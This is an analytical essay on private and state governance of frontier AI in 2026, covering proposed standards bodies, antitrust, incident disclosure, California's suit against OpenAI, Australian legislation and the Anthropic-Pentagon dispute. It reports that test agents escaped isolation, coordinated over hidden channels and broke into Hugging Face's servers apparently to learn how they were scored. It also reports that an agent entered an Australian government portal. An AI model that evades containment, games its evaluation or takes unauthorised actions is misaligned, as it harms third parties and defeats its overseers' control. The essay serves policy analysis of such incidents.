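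Another federal proposal, GAAIA, shows how much an audit depends on what the auditor is asked to check. CAISI would license private "independent verification organisations", and frontier developers would have to hire one. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* contrasts its audits with those under Illinois's SB 315, which check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. GAAIA's verifiers would also judge whether the framework is adequate and what the developer should do differently. They would catch a filter that works as intended but still lets 40% of malware requests through. However, the draft did not require developers to follow the verifiers' advice, so a company could ignore even a state-licensed verifier's reports.

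In all these designs, private experts do most of the technical work. The state's distinctive contribution is to make unwilling developers take part, and only the designs in the last three rows of the table include that.

### The cartel charge and antitrust law

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to CNA, he objected to who would write the safety rules, who would have a say in them and who would benefit, rather than to safety rules themselves.

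SAFA would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, and its three founders could gain from setting the threshold either high or low. If they set it just above their smaller competitors' models, those competitors would avoid the cost of testing but lose the prestige of the frontier label, which large customers may start to ask for. If the founders set it lower, a start-up with 50 staff may need the same tests as Google. The American Conservative makes a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals, and adds that the heaviest burden might fall on open-source developers, his strongest long-term competitors.

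Gomez has a commercial interest of his own, and Cohere scored lowest of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks SaferAI assessed. But Cohere then signed the Paris call, which six governments backed and which the American labs did not write alone. That makes it harder to dismiss his charge as an excuse for avoiding rules.

Hassabis's design partly addresses this by exempting start-up and university models that fall below the frontier and would give open-source developers seats on the board. SAFA's working group had not decided on membership when its plans became public, and it did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-source developers. They would avoid some costs, but may also have little say in standards that could apply to them later.

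The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If three developers agree to run the same biological-weapons test before every release, each still decides when to release and at what price, and industries often agree on common tests. An agreement not to train a more capable model before June is riskier because it resembles an agreement among oil producers to pump less. Lawyers have warned that American courts might treat it as an illegal restriction of output.

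Miller (2026) explains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits on their pace. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought the companies did not need a waiver to cooperate. Amodei may have been thinking of an agreement on speed, and Lehane of one on standards.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks until Washington provides leadership. The FTC would thus be watching the same companies both for breaking their safety promises and for coordinating too closely to keep them.

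Antitrust law limits a private body's ability to enforce its rules. The American chemical industry's association avoided penalizing its members, partly for fear of competition law, and they did not clean up faster than other companies. SAFA's obvious sanction would be to persuade cloud companies or large customers to shun a developer that failed its tests, but the developer could respond with an antitrust suit. Courts have shielded some rules of securities self-regulators from such suits because the SEC supervises those regulators. An industry body may therefore be freer to punish its members when a government supervises it.

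### Meta's case against common standards

Zuckerberg opposed the slowdown for a different reason, arguing that labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. Huang argued similarly at a meeting with the king in September, saying that each company is responsible for safe deployment and that this should not be left to a coordinated pause. Days later he added that if labs could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down".

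Zuckerberg's argument has some merit. A developer whose agents break into a customer's network will lose business, and several audits suggest that companies keep their promises when doing so is profitable. But the same audits suggest that companies are less reliable when it isn't, and in Gan's model of the race, developers that weigh only their own gains and losses move far too fast for the industry's common good.

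The accord's opening principle, that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, is close to Zuckerberg's and Huang's view. He called the accord "a start" for the industry. By signing, Meta agreed to help develop shared standards at regular meetings, so its refusal is only partial. But a standards body can't rely on companies agreeing to join when the ones it most needs to bind are those that doubt it most.

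### Binding rules and faster tests

Outside the industry, most critics consider any voluntary body too weak. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, sets minimum requirements for a federal framework: developers alone should not write the safety standards, and a government authority should make those standards mandatory and enforceable. ARI accepts that labs have deep expertise and should inform the rules. But it objects to letting those who might benefit from weak oversight decide the rules, and it cites developers' retreat from earlier safety commitments.

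Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom but doubts that the company winning the race should set the pace. Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability and regulation that would change the dynamics of the race.

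Supporters of industry standards reply that legislatures are too slow. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. A body that updated its tests every quarter, as Hassabis proposed, would have revised them four times between those dates. House Speaker Mike Johnson conceded in September that technological change had made the AI principles in an earlier House report "obsolete". Londono defends the accord partly for its flexibility.

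This is a good argument for letting specialists write the tests, but a much weaker one for letting companies decide whether to take them. A statute can require developers to pass the current tests and leave a technical body to update them. Hassabis's own final stage works this way. So does the plan Australia announced on 10 November, under which a new regulator would enforce safety duties and companies would have to respond to standards as they change, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

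Private bodies have not been especially quick either. The accord's signatories gave themselves four months to adopt minimum standards for their own controls. Hassabis wanted his body operating before the end of the year, and SAFA's target date has already slipped, with "early 2027" now a possibility. The delay is modest for a new institution, but AI agents were escaping from test environments while the companies were still discussing who should chair the new body.

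### Governance in search of a state

SAFA seems at first to contradict the theory that private rules need a threat of law. Three companies kept planning a standards body after the White House had dropped its own, and the president was openly hostile to a slowdown. If the companies had been motivated only by fear of federal regulation, they would probably have lost interest.

Other pressures could explain why they did not. Another incident like the one at Hugging Face could damage the whole industry, which gives its largest members a reason to act when the state won't. Competition for staff gives them another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is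 a rare description of how a professional community might enforce a norm without government, although Amodei, as Anthropic's chief executive, has strong reason to believe in it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight and settled for one without it. In September Amodei wrote that regulating all frontier companies was the most effective way to slow development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". By November he was proposing legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. His company may profit from rules that bind its rivals, as Cohere suspects, but the people who would run a purely private system do not think it could replace a public one.

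The state also started much of this private activity. The White House told the labs to agree on standards before it would do more. It set the accord's dates with the signatories, and the accord mentions later legislation. The promised external audit will become a legal duty in 2027 for developers covered by Illinois's SB 315. European enforcement powers had taken effect in August.

The accord therefore belongs in the shadow of hierarchy, but the federal threat of legislation was weak in September, when Trump opposed it and Congress was at an impasse. Roughly as theory predicts under a weak threat, the signatories made general promises, with no common tests and no penalty. They agreed to dates only in December, a month after elections that will give Democrats both houses of Congress. The elections may have prompted them to set dates, or six large companies may simply have needed about nine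 weeks to arrange a timetable.

SAFA could still become the better test of whether private norms can replace state authority. If it told a founding member to hold back a valuable model, and the member obeyed while no legislature was threatening to act, that would be strong evidence for private authority. But if SAFA opens, it will probably do so just as a new Congress takes up AI bills and several states begin to enforce their laws. Obedience then would be good for safety, but it would be hard to tell whether the member was deferring to SAFA or to the state and federal governments.

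## Cases in which private rules met an accident or a government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's planned standards authority has no record yet, but other private rules were tested in 2026. In July, OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop its AI agents from breaking into another company's computers. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, and it kept them when the US government tried to punish it by cutting it off from defence work.

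### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then joined an attack on the hosting platform Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents were apparently trying to learn how the test scored them. They got into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

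Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let them investigate on its premises. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI twice invited them back to examine more data, and they spent six days there. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of one of its models for the analysis.

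Their powers were narrow. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, they could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and they reported that it had not.

The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part and whether they hid their actions. It left out four that a regulator would probably have started with: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the attackers had got, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's repairs would prevent another one.

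Wijk and colleagues still called the exercise an excellent precedent, with good reason, since few companies show outsiders so much so soon after an accident. But a commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for independence. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, and thought legislators should require it for serious incidents if companies would not grant it.

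A full investigation, as METR describes it, would also go well beyond what OpenAI allowed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause, which could take weeks or months.

Compulsory access to evidence was missing here. A private industry authority could supply part of it by making each member sign a contract that admits investigators within a day of an accident and lets them publish their findings without the member's approval. But the authority would need a court to enforce the contract against a member that refused to comply, and a developer that had never joined could still deny investigators access.

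### Two pauses and a new set of controls

OpenAI changed its practices without waiting for a court. According to Axios, it announced on 18 August a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

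OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the controls now in place. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. It reviews a model before staff start to use it and again before release.

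These private measures slowed OpenAI in a race where time matters, and they came much faster than any law. The August pause began less than a month after the company disclosed the break-in, while California took nearly four months to sue.

They did less well on reliability. Another containment failure, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, led to the second pause. The 35-second limit helps only once someone has noticed a problem. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, according to an OpenAI presentation that Wijk and colleagues cite. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, so a future management under more commercial pressure could resume sooner.

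### What California could add

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rest on general law that could equally apply to a factory.

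Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, remedies no private investigator could seek. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

The private investigators had agreed not to examine whether there was a wider pattern, but the state has already learned something about it. California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is OpenAI's own and is not a count of cyberattacks. Bonta argues that even after a subpoena, the true extent of the violations is still unknown because OpenAI has not been open enough.

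The financial penalties might be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the model use the outside investigators needed in six days. The total would be far larger if the court counted every person who read a misleading statement. An order to change OpenAI's testing could matter more than either sum.

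The private response did not compensate Hugging Face, and California's case might not either. The state's claim for restoration concerns money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, not the cost of cleaning up after a break-in. Hugging Face could sue for that cost itself, but it would have to pay lawyers and prove its losses.

Federal agencies have not filled this gap. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, describes ten voluntary practices that three of them published in October for preparing for, responding to and reporting such incidents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. He works for a security vendor that could profit from this concern, but his objection fits what happened to Hugging Face.

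### An email to a public inbox

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent got into Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental* reports that the agent had been researching public spending on health, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor.

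The delay in reporting the incident was more serious. OpenAI learned of it in August but did not notify the government until mid-September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Its notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have responded better.

On 10 November Albanese and three other ministers announced that they would legislate mandatory duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman, which quotes the official release, lists six:

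- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
- respond to new standards as technology changes.

Many developers already do some of this voluntarily, but a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on those that don't. The official release described OpenAI's disclosure as "inadequate", but OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the June incident. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. It has not yet defined a frontier company or an incident, or specified how many hours or days "rapidly" allows.

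The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies, though it has not published the review. One recommendation is to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent" harm, for companies that did not take reasonable steps to stop their model from engaging in harmful conduct. Another is to explore protection for developers that report incidents and near misses. Officials could use a report to repair a system, but could use it against the company only in limited circumstances. This protection should lead developers to report more incidents, but it would also make some incidents harder to punish.

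OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they supported mandatory incident reporting. Companies may have a selfish reason to support it. A developer that reports ten incidents looks worse than a rival that had twenty and reported none, so the honest company gains when the law requires both to report. A private agreement could have the same effect among its members, but only if someone could discover unreported incidents.

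Statutes also have limits. Australia can pressure OpenAI because OpenAI sells products there. A developer with no Australian customers could ignore the new regulator, and the developer's agents could still enter an Australian portal over the internet.

The incident did not start the Australian government's move from voluntary to mandatory rules. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes a speech of 15 July, two months before OpenAI's email arrived, in which Albanese had already moved away from the voluntary approach. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, also promised standards with clear rules before the November announcement. The incident probably made incident reporting more prominent and gave ministers a good example.

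### How common late disclosure is

OpenAI disclosed one of its two incidents, the attack on Hugging Face, within two weeks, but took about three months to tell Australia about the other, the June intrusion. Neither case alone is enough to establish what developers normally do.

Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, although many of the 59 may have been too minor to count and some involved companies the law does not cover.

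Only 24% of the disclosures, or about 14, fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version. Other companies using the same model would need both facts to protect themselves. The real record is likely to be worse, because the ledger can't include undisclosed incidents.

The White House accord doesn't require a company to tell its victims anything. Reporting rules from the planned standards authority could shorten the delay for its members. But the agent that attacks a website can come from any developer, and the website's owner can't choose whether that developer is a member.

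### Two limits the Pentagon would not accept

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, both sides knew exactly what the private rule prohibited, and nobody had to uncover a breach.

The department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

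| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept such a term |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth calls the company a supply chain risk |
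| 3–6 March | Hegseth makes the finding formal; the department orders Claude's removal within 180 days |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a separate designation |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to hear the case again |
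| 18 November | The government opposes the request |

In February, Hegseth gave Anthropic a supply chain label that officials had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the label required military contractors, suppliers and partners to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The company therefore risked losing much more than its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million. Days before the designation, Hegseth had also proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin noted the contradiction in treating the company as both essential to national security and a threat to it.

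### One record, two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond before the ban. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, but that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics."

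The appeals court reached a different result, by two votes to one, because it applied a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The statute in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, but this act covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

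Both rulings stand for now. Lin's injunction blocks the broader designation, so private companies and federal agencies other than the Department of Defense can use Claude. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Contractors have to remove it only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The majority's reasoning gives developers that hope for military sales a reason to write limits into their contracts without training them into their models. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it trains limits into Claude. The department feared these limits might stop the model from performing a mission. Trained limits are usually far more effective than a contract clause because they work even when the customer ignores the contract.

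### Who should decide

The department argued that private suppliers should not dictate how the armed forces conduct operations. It had evidence for its concern. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms. If a model refused an order during a battle, soldiers could die. Voters also can't remove an AI company's management the way they can remove a president whose wars they dislike.

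Anthropic's case rests partly on its technical knowledge. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports its argument that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone. Suppose a model wrongly identifies one target in 200 as hostile. A developer that has measured this may understand the danger better than an officer who has seen the model succeed in 50 exercises. Anthropic also worries about what AI-assisted surveillance would do to civil liberties. On that issue its technical knowledge gives it less authority, because how much surveillance a society should accept is a political question.

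The department has a stronger case than Anthropic on who should command a military operation, but a weaker one on the penalty. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else without threatening the supplier's business with other companies. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson took a similar view in her dissent, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as grounds for a blacklist, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

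Neither argument does much for the people the limits were meant to protect. An American under surveillance is not a party to the contract, and a term allowing "any lawful use" protects that person only as far as the law does. Congress could put both of Anthropic's limits into law, which would bind the department whichever model it bought. Until then, any protection beyond existing law depends on each supplier's terms.

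Within a day of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected concerns about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but OpenAI also accepted use for all lawful purposes. How far its terms differ from Anthropic's depends on how much existing law already restricts those uses. Anthropic could refuse terms for itself, but it had no authority to stop OpenAI from accepting them. An agreement among all the large developers to set the same limits might have been stronger, but it would have risked an antitrust case as well as a blacklist.

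The dispute also reverses the usual shadow of hierarchy, because the state threatened a company to make it loosen its rules. Anthropic kept its limits anyway, which is good evidence that a private rule can survive strong government pressure. But Anthropic needed protection from that government, which no industry body could provide. It got that protection from a judge applying the Constitution, so it was relying on one part of the state to restrain another.

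### What the full court could change

The appeals court has not announced whether all its judges will hear the case. The government told the court in November that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

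Most usage policies will never face this kind of opposition. A bank that dislikes a developer's terms can switch to another developer, but it can't order the developer's other customers to leave. Anthropic could also afford to fight in two courts at once, while a small hosting platform in the same position might have given in by the February deadline.

If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, a company that sells to governments could state its limits openly and risk losing only the contract. If the September ruling stands, other federal agencies could use the same law to exclude a supplier whose built-in safeguards they consider a danger to national security.
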